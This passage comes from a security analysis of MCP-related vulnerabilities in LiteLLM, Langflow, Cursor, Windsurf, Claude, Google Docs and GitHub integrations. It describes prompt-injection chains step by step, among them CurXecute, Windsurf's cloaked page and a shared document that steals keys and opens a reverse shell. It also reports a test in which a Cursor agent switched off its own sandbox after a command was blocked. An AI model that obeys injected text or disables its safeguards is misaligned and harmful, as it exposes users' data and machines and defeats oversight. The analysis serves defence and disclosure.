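LiteLLM, a gateway that companies use to send requests to models from different suppliers, also included a list of allowed commands in its fix. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) write in *Security Update* that LiteLLM now accepts only `npx`, `uvx`, `python`, `python3`, `node`, `docker` and `deno`, unless the operator adds more. It checks the command name when a user submits a configuration and again just before launch, so it also catches configurations saved before the update. Judging by what happened to Flowise, an attacker could get around the list by using one of the seven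 allowed commands.

The more valuable part of the fix restricts who can reach the launcher. LiteLLM has two endpoints (addresses at which its server accepts requests) for testing an MCP server before saving it. They now require an administrator's role. Previously, any valid LiteLLM API key was enough, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026). (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.) A company may give such keys to many employees and programs that have no reason to run commands on the gateway.

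This flaw is also the one with evidence of real attacks. Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting litellm package* (2026) rates its exploit maturity as "Attacked". It also lists an EPSS score, the estimated probability of exploitation within the next 30 days, of 53.7%, which is higher than for almost all other vulnerabilities. Neither the rating nor the score measures how many operators suffered losses.

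#### Langflow's series of fixes

Langflow, another visual tool for building AI workflows, belongs to IBM. OX Security used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, to find 915 copies open to the internet. Only logged-in users were supposed to reach the settings page, but Langflow logged visitors in automatically. IBM's *Security Bulletin* on a different flaw confirms that, by default, anyone could request an access token with the highest privileges without a password. With that token, an attacker could add a STDIO server and run a command.

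The researchers reported this on 11 January 2026 and, after repeated attempts to contact the maintainers, received the first direct acknowledgement on 18 March. Over the summer, IBM disclosed one gap after another in the same part of the product:

- On 2 July, IBM (2026) disclosed that Langflow launched servers from configuration files after checking only that the files were valid JSON. Version 1.10.1 fixed this.
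- A record published on 30 July, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12940* (2026), covers environment variables. Langflow blocked a list of dangerous ones, but the list was missing three that let an attacker run code without logging in.
- On 31 July, IBM's *Security Bulletin* listed seven flaws in Langflow's MCP features. One was poor checking of the command field. Another let users open the server's own files through Docker's arguments. Version 1.11.0 fixed all seven.
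- On 10 September came a flaw in the component that adds MCP tools to a workflow. As OffSeq's *CVE-2026-81941* describes it, a logged-in user without administrator rights could set this component to STDIO and run commands, despite two settings meant to prevent exactly that. HOL (2026) gives 1.11.6 as the fixed version.

Each attack takes a different route but gives the attacker the same power. IBM was adding to a list of bad inputs, and a launcher has many inputs. Langflow could also read the configuration from several places, each needing its own check, which probably made the problem harder to fix.

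It's unclear which update fixed the original vulnerability. OX Security's advisory gives no CVE number for it and lists all versions as affected. CVE-2026-17623, the July entry about the command field, sounds very similar, but IBM describes a logged-in attacker and doesn't credit OX Security.

### The state of the CVEs

The advisory has 17 entries, 12 of which have a CVE number. The table leaves out three unnamed products and the code editor Windsurf, where the command got in through prompt injection. The statuses in the table come from OX Security's two lists and, for Langflow and LiteLLM, from the suppliers and vulnerability records.

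| Product | CVE | Who could run a command | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Anyone who could reach the interface, or a web page the user opened | No fix listed |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Holders of an API key | Fixed in 1.83.7 |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Anyone who could reach the interface | No fix listed |
| LangBot | CVE-2026-54449 | Logged-in users | Versions up to 4.10.0 affected |
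| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Anyone who could reach the interface | No fix listed |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Anyone who registered | "Patched" in the overview, all versions affected in the advisory |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | Anyone who could reach it over the network | No fix listed; the official website is unaffected |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Anyone who could reach the interface | No fix listed |
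| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Users who could define tasks | Warning added in 0.72.0 |
| Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | Users who could add servers | Versions *after* 3.1.0 listed as affected, possibly a slip for "before" |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Anyone who could send the server a configuration | Hosted service fixed; 0.15.0 listed as affected |
| Langflow | None | Anyone who could reach the server | Related flaws fixed up to 1.11.6 |
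| Letta | None | Logged-in users | Hosted service fixed; all versions listed as affected |

The table in OX Security's overview lists CVE-2026-33224 for both Bisheng and Jaaz, almost certainly because of a copying error. The advisory lists that number for Bisheng and CVE-2026-30616 for Jaaz, which is one of four consecutive numbers assigned to products in this disclosure. The overview's total of ten CVEs is still correct, because the table has ten products.

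The severity scores may also be misleading. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026), the record for the first LiteLLM flaw, gives it 9.8 out of 10. Dholakia and Jaffer insist that an attacker needed a valid key to exploit it, but the record doesn't mention a login, which may be why the score is so high. The Langflow flaw with the environment variables has the same score, and an attacker could exploit it without logging in.

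### Where 200,000 servers come from

Press coverage of the disclosure mostly repeated three of OX Security's numbers: developers had downloaded the affected packages more than 150 million times, over 7,000 servers were open to the internet, and up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable.

Apart from the usual problems with download counts, the first number includes every copy of code that can launch a program, whether or not an outsider can control what it launches. For example, it includes the copy downloaded by a developer who writes `python` and `weather_server.py` into their own application, even though no outsider can change what that copy runs. OX Security makes this distinction in its own technical account, which describes a fixed command as intended behaviour and a command taken from user input as bad practice.

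The figure of 7,000 comes from a scan. According to the news article *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, OX Security's researchers found 7,000 servers on public internet addresses with the STDIO transport active. But STDIO connects two processes on the same machine and has no network address, so a scan can't detect it from outside the machine. A scan can identify a product that is known to support STDIO, but it can't show whether a stranger can reach the launch setting of a particular installation, or whether its operator has required a login or installed an update.

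The article reports that OX Security extrapolated its figure of "up to" 200,000 installations from the result of the scan, which adds about 28 installations for each one found. Nobody has tested these additional installations. If they didn't turn up in a scan of public addresses, many may be behind a firewall, where an attacker on the internet can't send them a configuration. The number that such an attacker could reach may therefore be well below 200,000.

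The six live services and the twelve CVEs are much better evidence. They show that the same mistake occurred in multiple products, including commercial ones, although the number of exposed machines is unknown.

### Whose job is it to check the command?

OX Security's researchers repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the SDKs, but Anthropic declined. By their account, Anthropic considers the way STDIO starts servers a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking input. MCPProxy (2026) reports that Anthropic updated its security guidance to recommend using STDIO adapters "with caution", a change the researchers considered ineffective.

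Many other maintainers took Anthropic's position about their own products. The advisory lists 13 projects whose maintainers rejected a report, including LangChain's MCP adapter, NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit and GitHub Copilot. Some replied that their product is meant to let users run code. Others said that they only supply the transport, so the developers who use it must secure their own applications. A third reply was that the code runs in a sandbox, away from other users' data. OX Security concedes this point but notes that an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or relay traffic.

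Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* summarises a broader objection from the security company ARMO, that STDIO is no more dangerous than `git clone` or `npm install`, which developers use every day to fetch other people's code. This is fair for a laptop. Any program that starts other programs works this way, and Penligent, another security company, points out that a client has to start a program to talk to a local server. But the comparison doesn't cover Langflow or Fay, because someone who types `npm install` is allowed to use the machine, whereas these products let strangers run commands on it.

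Strictly speaking, the bug was in the web products. OX Security goes too far when it writes that any developer who builds on MCP inherits the exposure, since a developer who sets the command in advance doesn't. But Patch Day Alert reasonably replied to ARMO that if a dozen or more teams misuse the same function in the same way, its designers bear some responsibility. Other researchers had already reported similar flaws one at a time, in LibreChat, WeKnora and MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own debugging tool.

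The maintainers understood what the transport does. Cantina quotes notes from their meeting on 31 March 2026, two weeks before the disclosure, that read "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution." This is much less obvious to a developer who reads `StdioServerParameters` in a code sample, although the SDK's comment on the command field explains that it names the executable to run.

### What each remedy would have stopped

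OX Security made several proposals, and they differ a great deal in strength.

One of OX Security's proposals was to make developers set an SDK flag, `allow_unsafe_command_execution`, before they could run arbitrary commands. This might have made the developers of Fay or LangBot reconsider connecting a web form to the launcher. Flowise's developers would have learned nothing new from it, because they already knew about the danger. The flag also has a practical problem. OX Security's own example sets it for an ordinary `python` command written by the developer, which the SDK can't distinguish from the same command submitted through a web form. If every local server needs the flag, developers will copy it with the sample code and soon stop noticing it.

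Another proposal was an allow-list of programs. In the version that daily.dev reports, the SDKs would by default block high-risk programs such as `bash`, a common shell. This would have stopped the crudest attempts on every product in the table, but not an attacker who had read about Flowise, because the SDK would still have to permit `python` and `npx`, which ordinary servers need to start.

OX Security also suggested that developers define the complete commands in advance and let users choose from a list. Cantina similarly recommends that the user pick an approved server by name and the platform look up how to start it. This would have prevented all the attacks on web products described here, provided that the list also fixed the arguments and environment variables. An attacker who changed a request to Letta could only have named a server that Letta had already approved, and Langflow would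 have had no user-supplied values to filter.

The drawback is that users can't add a local server the operator hasn't approved. That may be acceptable for a hosted service, but on a laptop it would defeat much of the purpose of MCP, which lets people write and install servers as they like. The list also needs protection from tampering. In the Windsurf attack, for example, the editor's own AI agent could change the file that contained the launch commands.

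A mandatory login, which is independent of the SDK, would have kept strangers out of Fay, Langchain-Chatchat and Langflow, but it would not have kept out a malicious Letta customer. A sandbox would still have let every command run, but it would have limited the damage.

OX Security argues that a change to the SDKs would protect every product built on them at once, but it would take longer because each supplier has to adopt the new SDK and each operator has to install the update. One could expect at most a modest benefit from the flag and the list of programs, but they would also take little effort to add. The subject is still open for the maintainers, since the Model Context Protocol's description of its security group lists the isolation of STDIO processes as an area the group shares with the transports working group.

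## Code editors that rewrite their own tool settings: Cursor and Windsurf

An AI code editor stores the commands that launch its MCP servers in a text file, and its AI agent can edit text files. If the agent can write to that file, and the editor starts whatever the file lists, an attacker without direct access to the user's settings can run a command on the user's computer by getting the right instruction into the agent's context.

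Researchers demonstrated this on Cursor in August 2025 and on Windsurf in April 2026. Neither disclosure involved real victims, and the vulnerability records for both flaws listed exploitation as "none" when they were published.

### A text file that starts programs

Cursor reads its list of MCP servers from a file called `mcp.json`. One copy, in the user's home folder, applies to every project, and a project can have its own copy in a subfolder called `.cursor`. An entry for the weather server would look like this:

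```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "weather": {
      "command": "python",
      "args": ["weather_server.py"]
    }
  }
}
```

These two settings, a program and its arguments, are the same ones that the web products let strangers fill in. In mid-2025, Cursor started any new entry as soon as it appeared in the home folder's copy, without asking for confirmation. This was convenient for a user who had just pasted in an entry to try a server, but Cursor also did it when its own agent had written the entry.

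### CurXecute: from a Slack message to a running program

Abu (2025), in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*, describes an attack that he and his colleagues at Aim Labs, a security research team, named CurXecute. The Hacker News adds what the user does at each stage:

1. The user connects Cursor to an honest server for Slack, the workplace chat service.
2. The attacker posts a message in a public Slack channel. It contains an instruction to "improve" `mcp.json` by adding an entry.
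3. The user opens a new chat in Cursor and asks for a summary of their Slack messages. The model calls the Slack server, which returns the attacker's message with the others.
4. The agent follows the instruction and suggests an edit to `mcp.json`. Cursor offers the user a choice between accepting and rejecting the edit, but has already saved it to disk.
5. Cursor finds the new entry and runs its command. If the user now rejects the edit, it's too late.

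The researchers' command only created an empty file. A real attacker's command would have run with the developer's permissions.

An attacker needs an account in the company's Slack workspace to post in the channel, which rules out most strangers. Another of Abu's examples is a server for a customer support inbox, which anyone can write to.

The attack relied on two design decisions: Cursor saved suggested edits before the user had accepted them, and it started new servers without asking. Changing either one would have stopped the attack as Abu describes it, because the user could have rejected the edit before the server started.

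### Which version fixed it?

Aim Labs reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor's developers merged a patch the next day. They released version 1.3 on 29 July, and Aim Labs published its findings on 1 August. French noted in *Cursor flaw risks RCE from prompt injections on MCP server, researchers say* that Cursor had not yet posted its own advisory. The CVE record followed on 5 August.

Abu and The Hacker News give 1.3 as the fixed version. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-54135*, gives 1.3.9 and lists all earlier versions as vulnerable. Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136* and AhnLab's *Cursor Security Update Advisory (CVE-2025-54135)* also give 1.3.9, although AhnLab lists only 1.2.1 and earlier as affected. The sources therefore disagree on whether releases from 1.3 up to, but not including, 1.3.9 were vulnerable, and a cautious user would have assumed they were.

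The sources may disagree because they describe slightly different flaws. MITRE's record concerns files inside the project. Cursor asked for approval before the agent *edited* a dotfile (a hidden settings file whose name starts with a dot) but not before it *created* one, so the attack works only if the project has no `.cursor/mcp.json` yet. NSFOCUS's *Cursor Remote Code Execution Vulnerability (CVE-2025-54135)* adds the condition that the user has turned on Auto-Run, which lets the agent act without asking. Abu mentions neither condition, and his example uses the copy in the home folder. Cursor may have closed one route in 1.3 and the other by 1.3.9, but this is a guess.

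Enginsight's *CVE-2025-54135* lists severity scores of 8.6 out of 10 from GitHub and 8.5 from NIST, the American standards institute, but OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025) shows that both gave every component of the score the same rating.

Cursor's advisory, which SecurityWeek quotes, describes the file write as dangerous if an attacker chains it with "a separate prompt injection vulnerability". This wording makes the attack sound harder than it was, because no editor has a patch for prompt injection. In practice, the file write was the only bug the attacker needed.

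### Windsurf: a prompt copied from a website

Windsurf belongs to the company Cognition, and its agent is called Cascade. In April 2026, OX Security described an attack on it as part of the disclosure about launch commands:

1. The victim visits the attacker's website and copies a prompt that looks legitimate.
2. Windsurf requests content from the site, presumably because the prompt contains a link. The site recognises the request and returns a different page from the one the victim saw, with an instruction for the agent.
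3. The agent proposes an edit to Windsurf's MCP settings. Windsurf doesn't show the victim what will change, and it modifies the file.
4. Windsurf immediately starts the new server, which runs the attacker's command.

Because of the switch in step 2, the victim could have read both the web page and the prompt carefully and found nothing wrong.

An attacker's change stays in the settings file, so it can outlast the conversation in which the agent made it. The CVE record, which GCVE (2026) reproduces, dates from 15 April 2026 and lists version 1.9544.26. OX Security rates the flaw as critical, while vuln.today's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026) gives it a score of 8.0, which is high. That score is for a local attack, although the record refers to "remote attackers".

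An earlier warning about Windsurf's handling of MCP came in 2025 from the security blog Embrace The Red. Its post *Windsurf MCP Integration* recommended letting users choose which of a new server's tools need their approval, as most other editors already did. Windsurf's chief executive then contacted the blogger to say that the company was working on fixes for his reports.

### Has Cognition fixed the Windsurf flaw?

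The public evidence doesn't settle whether the company patched the flaw. Kwon, in *It's not a bug, it's spec*, writes that the company shipped a patch and that everyone agrees it did, but he gives no version number or source. OX Security's overview, however, lists the flaw as "Reported", the status it uses for products without a fix, and its advisory lists all versions as affected. Either page may be out of date.

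The evidence is better for one half of the flaw, saving an edit before the user approves it. The security company Wiz tested six AI coding assistants for a different attack, which it published in July 2026 as *GhostApproval*. It found that Windsurf 1.9566, a later build than the one in the CVE record, still wrote changes to disk before the accept and reject buttons appeared. Wiz had reported this to Cognition on 2 March. Cognition acknowledged the report on 23 June but had sent no further news when Wiz published. Shortly afterwards, clinesec wrote in *GhostApproval and the Coding-Agent Supply Chain* that Windsurf had not shipped a fix or answered journalists.

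If Wiz ran its test before the March report, the test came before the CVE record and can't show what Cognition did afterwards. Wiz also didn't test whether Windsurf starts a new MCP server on its own.

The product has changed considerably since then. Cognition's changelog for its Devin desktop application, which still reads settings from a "legacy Windsurf directory", has entries up to December 2026. In November, Devin (2026) added a menu that shows a session's MCP servers and lets the user turn each one on or off. This helps users notice a server they never added, but only if they look, and a command that runs at launch can run before they do. Users have no good reason to assume that a fixed version exists until Cognition names one.

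### What "zero-click" means in these two cases

OX Security's overview lists "Zero-Click Prompt Injection in leading AI IDEs (Windsurf, Cursor)", but further down the same page it names Windsurf as the only editor where the attack required "zero user interaction". (An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with other programming tools built in.) The advisory supports the second statement. It reports that Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot all require at least one user action before the agent can edit the settings file, so Cursor doesn't belong under the "Zero-Click" heading.

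| Attack | What the victim does first | Approval needed before the command runs |
|---|---|---|
| CurXecute on Cursor (2025) | Connects a Slack server and asks for a summary of messages | None in Abu's account |
| Windsurf (2026) | Visits the attacker's site, copies a prompt and uses it | None |
| Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot (2026) | Not described | At least one, to allow the edit to the settings file |

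The overview also names VS Code as vulnerable. The advisory lists GitHub Copilot instead, which is probably the same case, because Copilot runs inside VS Code. OX Security doesn't describe the dialogs in these products, so "at least one" could mean a single keypress or several decisions.

CurXecute could reasonably be called zero-click, because the victim only uses the product in the ordinary way. People connect a Slack server to summarise messages, and the victim never has to interact with the attacker. Abu, however, reserves the term for EchoLeak, an earlier attack in which a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data.

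The Windsurf attack has a weaker claim to working without user interaction, because the victim has to visit a particular website and then trust a prompt from it. This is plausible, since developers do copy prompts from the web, but the attacker has to attract the victim and win their trust, much as in ordinary phishing. The attack then needs no approval from the victim, so the CVE record's phrase "without further user interaction" is more accurate than the overview's wording.

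The attack in OX Security's technical account starts with the website and the copied prompt, but a version without the copied prompt is plausible. According to the CVE record, the attack begins when Windsurf processes HTML that the attacker controls. An agent could fetch such a page on its own while looking up documentation. Kwon also describes a chain that starts as soon as the victim opens a project, but he reports no test of it.

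The severity scores don't help here, because both records list user interaction as "none". That rating is supposed to show whether anyone other than the attacker has to take part, and in both attacks someone does, even if they only ask for a summary.

### Anthropic's argument from user permission

Anthropic rejected the report about coding tools, telling OX Security that this was not a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* presents this statement as a reply to the whole disclosure, but it only makes sense for products such as Claude Code, where an agent asks the user before changing a file. On a Langflow server, a stranger can submit a command without the operator's permission.

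Kwon objects that this permission amounts to little more than having installed the editor, because the editor doesn't ask before each write. That's true of Windsurf, but Anthropic wasn't speaking for Windsurf, and Claude Code does ask. If a user reads a dialog showing that the agent wants to add a certain command to the list of servers and then agrees, it's fair to hold the user partly responsible.

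The argument therefore depends on what the dialog shows. According to OX Security, users can allow the edit without knowing what the new configuration contains or what it is for. If the dialog shows only that the agent wants to edit a `.json` file, the user is approving a text change and has no reason to suspect that it will start a program.

Wiz gives a more detailed example of an uninformative dialog. Its researchers prepared a project containing a symbolic link, a file that redirects anything written to it to another file. The link had the harmless name `project_settings.json` but pointed to a sensitive file outside the project. In one test of Claude Code, the model identified the target in its reasoning as Claude's own settings file, but the dialog showed the user only the question "Make this edit to project_settings.json?", without naming the file that would change.

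Anthropic rejected this report as well. It argued that the user had confirmed their trust in the folder at the start of the session and had then approved the edit. It later told Wiz that a warning about symbolic links had shipped in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz sent its report. Wiz, however, lists version 2.1.42 as affected, so the two accounts conflict unless the warning didn't cover every case. Wiz confirms that versions from 2.1.173 show a warning. Amazon, Google and Cursor treated the same problem in their products as a vulnerability and fixed it.

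The trust prompt at the start of a session is even weaker evidence of consent to a particular change. Gal Weizman of Forever Security, who found several flaws in the browsers inside AI coding tools, says that "everyone just hits 'Trust'" because the tools are unusable otherwise. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft both cited this prompt when they declined his reports. Weizman has an interest in the matter, but his point is hard to dispute. A user who trusts a folder hasn't seen the command that an agent later adds to the settings, and in the CurXecute attack the malicious text didn't come from the folder.

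Anthropic's reply is reasonable if the dialog shows the real file and the full command, and makes clear that the command will run. Otherwise, a user who clicks the button has not knowingly agreed to run that command.

### An agent that can change its own limits

Editors let agents change files fairly freely because most such changes are easy to undo. A developer who dislikes an edit to a program can restore the old version, with no harm to the computer. Cursor and Windsurf treated the file that lists MCP servers the same way, but saving an edit to that file started a program, so an agent with permission to edit it could also run commands.

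The same weakness affects other settings. An editor's configuration may determine which commands run without the user's approval and whether the agent works in a sandbox. An agent that can change these settings can remove its own restrictions, either because an attacker's text leads it to or because it is trying to finish a task. Kwon describes an attack on Kiro, Amazon's code editor, in which injected text led the agent to add a wildcard to the list of trusted commands, so that every command was trusted.

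An agent can change its own security settings without an attacker telling it to. In one of Forever Security's tests on Cursor, a web page contained a hidden command, the agent asked to run it, and the user approved with one press of Enter. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. The test illustrates why an agent shouldn't be able to turn off its own safeguards, although the attack didn't work every time and Cursor patched the flaw on 1 October 2026.

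### Locked settings and a fresh approval for each server

One fix is to make the editor's file-editing tool refuse to write to the agent's own settings. The refusal has to cover new files as well as existing ones, because Cursor's approval rule for dotfiles failed by not covering new files. The editor also has to resolve symbolic links before it checks a path, or a link can bypass the rule.

Even then, the agent may be able to change the settings through the terminal, since coding agents can usually run terminal commands, which can write to a file without going through the editing tool. Ordinary file permissions don't prevent this, because the agent runs as the user and can change whatever the user can. Preventing it requires a sandbox that makes the settings read-only for the agent and for every program it starts.

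The other fix is for the editor to ask the user before it starts a server for the first time. It should show the complete command and run nothing until the user agrees, as MCP's security guidance already requires for one-click installation. Wiz also recommends that a confirmation dialog block the action until the user approves it, rather than offer to undo it afterwards. This check works however the entry got into the file, whether through an editing tool, a terminal command or a downloaded project.

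The approval also has to cover the contents of the entry. Tenable describes a second Cursor flaw from the same summer, MCPoison, in which Cursor tied its approval only to a server's name, so an attacker could later replace the command behind it. Pinning the whole entry, as with tool descriptions, would prevent this.

Either repair would have stopped both attacks, as long as the user didn't approve the strange command. Requiring approval is probably the better one to add first, because it takes less work to build and doesn't depend on finding every route to the file. It also adds little work for the user, since the agent can still suggest a server and fill in the entry. Most people rarely add servers, so they are less likely to click through the dialog without reading it.

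Neither repair stops the injection. In the CurXecute scenario, the attacker's message would still reach the model, which could still follow its instructions using the tools it already had. For example, if the Slack server lets the agent post messages, the attacker could try, without any change to the settings file, to have the agent copy something private into the public channel.

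## A shared document that makes a coding agent run code

If the user already lets a coding agent run programs without asking, the agent can run an attacker's program without first changing its settings. The security company Lakera demonstrated this with Cursor connected to a Google Docs server. In the demonstration, a developer asks for a specification, and Cursor retrieves a document that a stranger has shared and runs the stranger's script on the developer's computer.

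This was a staged attack with no real victims. sammorrowdrums (2026), in *mcp-security-workshop*, a catalogue of attacks on MCP, dates it to September 2025.

### From a search result to stolen keys

Google Docs lets anyone share a document with another user without a notification. The document then turns up in the recipient's searches alongside files from colleagues. Lakera's attack takes advantage of this:

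1. The attacker shares many documents with people at a company, under titles such as "Meeting Notes" or "Latest Project Specifications".
2. A developer who has connected the Google Docs server asks Cursor for the latest technical requirements.
3. The model calls the server to search for them, and the server returns one of the attacker's documents.
4. Text in the document leads the agent to download a Python script from a public web page and run it.
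5. Cursor runs the script without an approval prompt, because the developer has put Python on the allow-list.

The developer never opens the document. The attacker can also disguise the command as a routine step, and a developer who notices it is too late to stop the theft.

The script collected environment variables, SSH keys, and credentials for Amazon's cloud service and for Git, which most programmers use to manage source code. It also took the tokens that the Google Docs server used. With what it collected, an attacker could act as the developer in the company's cloud accounts and code repositories.

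The script then set up a *reverse shell*, a connection that the victim's computer opens to the attacker's, through which the attacker can send commands. To keep this access, the script altered the files that run whenever a new terminal session starts. To end the attack, the developer would therefore have to clean up those files and replace every key the script could have read, as well as delete the document.

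### Approving Python means approving any script

By default, Cursor requires the user's approval before it runs a terminal command. Users commonly add interpreters such as Python to the allow-list of commands that run without approval, which Lakera attributes to "permission fatigue".

An interpreter is a program that runs whatever code it receives. A developer who allow-lists Python to run one script therefore approves every Python script, including any that an attacker writes later. Flowise's list of permitted commands had the same weakness.

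Even if the developer could narrow the entry to the command `python run_tests.py`, an attacker's text could have the agent edit that file before running it. The narrower entry is safe only if the agent can't modify `run_tests.py` or any other code that file loads. Lakera recommends keeping interpreters off the list, which brings back the approval prompts the developer wanted to avoid.

### What has to go right for the attacker

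The attack requires a connected Google Docs server and an account that accepts documents from outsiders. Administrators can restrict sharing to trusted domains, which would keep out an attacker with an ordinary Google account. The agent's allow-list also has to include an interpreter. The developer has to ask for something that matches a hostile document, and the search has to return that document rather than the genuine one. An attacker can improve the odds by sharing many documents with many people.

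Finally, the model has to follow the text. Lakera gives no success rate, so its demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. Lakera argues that an attacker can refine the text offline until it works reliably. That's plausible, because the attacker can use the same editor as the victim, but a text that works on one model may fail after the next update.

Lakera calls the attack zero-click. The label fits insofar as asking for a specification is ordinary use, but the developer had to weaken Cursor's default settings first. Lakera also claims that in all earlier work the victim passes the malicious material directly to the editor, but in the earlier CurXecute attack the agent came across the attacker's message while summarising Slack. The Google Docs attack reaches more people, though, because posting in a company's Slack requires an account there.

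### Is there a bug to patch?

Lakera says no, because the attack uses only intended functions. Google Docs gave the recipient access to a shared document. The server returned a document that the developer's account could read, and Cursor ran a command that the developer had approved in advance.

A specification is full of instructions, and a genuine one might well require a setup script, so the model is not clearly at fault for following the document's instructions. CurXecute, by contrast, depended on Cursor saving edits too early, a defect that a programmer can find and correct.

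Each supplier could still break the chain as Lakera describes it. Google could keep strangers' documents out of search results until the recipient opens them, the server could leave out documents from other organisations, and Cursor could refuse to allow-list a bare interpreter. These changes would also inconvenience honest users, such as a developer who needs a specification from an outside contractor.

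A similar dispute followed in February 2026. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes how an entry in Google Calendar could lead Claude to run code through an extension on the user's computer. A request as vague as "take care of it" was enough. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, the flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* reports that Anthropic nevertheless had no plans to fix it. The attack works only where Claude has both a calendar connection and an extension that can run code, so LayerX's figure of 10,000 users may overstate how many were exposed.

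### A public issue that exposes private repositories

An attacker can also do harm without running any code. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, May 2025) describes a leak through GitHub's official MCP server. GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can file an *issue*, such as a bug report, on a typical public repository. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a repository's files, and anyone can read one on a public repository.

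The researchers created a user with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private ones. They connected the account to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, and filed a malicious issue on the game's repository. When the user asked Claude to look at the open issues, the agent read the malicious one, collected information from the private repositories, and put it in a pull request on the public repository. The leaked details included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

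Willison reproduces the issue's text in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. It is a friendly request to give the project's author more recognition, and it needed no technical trickery.

Invariant Labs calls this a critical vulnerability "with" the GitHub server, but also writes that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub can't solve the problem with a patch. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* likewise describes everything as "working as designed". The attacker gets less than in the Google Docs case, because the agent can leak only what the GitHub server can reach, and the attacker gains no lasting access to the computer. But the attack has fewer requirements, since it takes only one popular server and no allow-listed interpreter.

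### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

In both cases, the agent read a stranger's text, had access to data the stranger couldn't see, and could send that data to the stranger. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls this combination the *lethal trifecta*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally, all in the same agent. Removing any one of these prevents an attacker from using injected text to steal data, even if the model follows the injected instructions.

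The combination can arise from servers that are each safe to use alone:

| Tools in the session | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| File server that reads local files | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Web server that fetches pages | No | Yes | Yes, within the address it requests |
| Both of these servers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GitHub server alone | Private repositories | Public issues | Public pull requests |
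| Google Docs server, with Python allow-listed in Cursor | Documents and local files | Strangers' documents | Any script with internet access |

With only the file server connected, a hostile sentence in a downloaded file might mislead the model, but the model has no tool for sending the user's files to anyone. With only the web server connected, a hostile page can reach the model, but the session contains little worth stealing. If the user connects both, a page can lead the model to read a private file and then request a web address that includes the text it read, even though neither server's code has changed.

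The web server can send data out, which is easy to miss because fetching a page looks like reading. Claude's built-in page-fetching tool, which isn't an MCP server, guarded against this by opening only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on pages it had already fetched. Willison recounts in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* how Ayush Paul found in 2026 that a malicious site could offer Claude a series of links, and that Claude's choices would reveal private details. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

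Untrusted content can be just as hard to spot. *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* (Willison, 2025) describes an attack by the security company Zenity on Cursor and Jira, a task-tracking system. Many companies automatically turn customers' support emails into Jira tickets, so anyone who can email the support desk can put text in Jira, even though a developer may think of it as internal.

MCP's maintainers agree that the combination matters. Their post on tool annotations describes risk as "a property of the session, not of any single server" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). For example, whether a tool for searching email is safe depends on what other tools the agent has. The post also singles out tools that run code. As the table shows, a script can both read files and use the internet, so an agent that can run scripts has all three parts of the trifecta once it reads a stranger's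 text.

The trifecta describes data theft, but an attacker may have another goal. In an attack that sammorrowdrums attributes to the company Tramlines, injected text led an agent to transfer ownership of an application on Heroku, a hosting service, to the attacker. This attack requires untrusted content and a powerful tool, but no private data has to leave the session.

### Removing one of the three

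Willison notes that vendors usually fix such leaks in their own products by blocking the route through which data gets out, but can't do the same for combinations that users assemble themselves. He concludes that these users must avoid the combination.

The GitHub server contains all three parts, so GitHub could at least let users remove one. Its measures since then vary in how much they would have helped against Invariant Labs' attack:

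- In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories and blocking those that contain a detected secret, such as an access key. The scan is useful against stolen credentials, but a salary or a plan to move abroad doesn't look like a key.
- In December, GitHub (2025) announced that the server now strips invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests. An issue written in plain sight would pass.
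- The same release added Lockdown mode, which withholds issues, pull requests and comments on public repositories unless their author has permission to change the repository. This would have stopped the attack, provided that the user had turned it on.

Lockdown mode removes most untrusted content, but it also hides honest bug reports from outsiders, which are often the reason for having public issues. DevClass called an early proposal for such a filter "interesting but crude". Classmethod tried the feature in August 2026 and describes the same rule in *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026).

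Users can also choose the server's read-only mode, which stops the agent from sending data out through a pull request. This protects the data only if no other connected server can send it out. *Model Context Protocol* puts the use of read-only mode at about 17%.

Invariant Labs proposed letting an agent use only one repository per session. Under this rule, the agent in its demonstration could have read the malicious issue but not the private repositories. The rule is simple to enforce, but it hinders legitimate work across several repositories and doesn't cover other servers.

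### How often the pieces fit together

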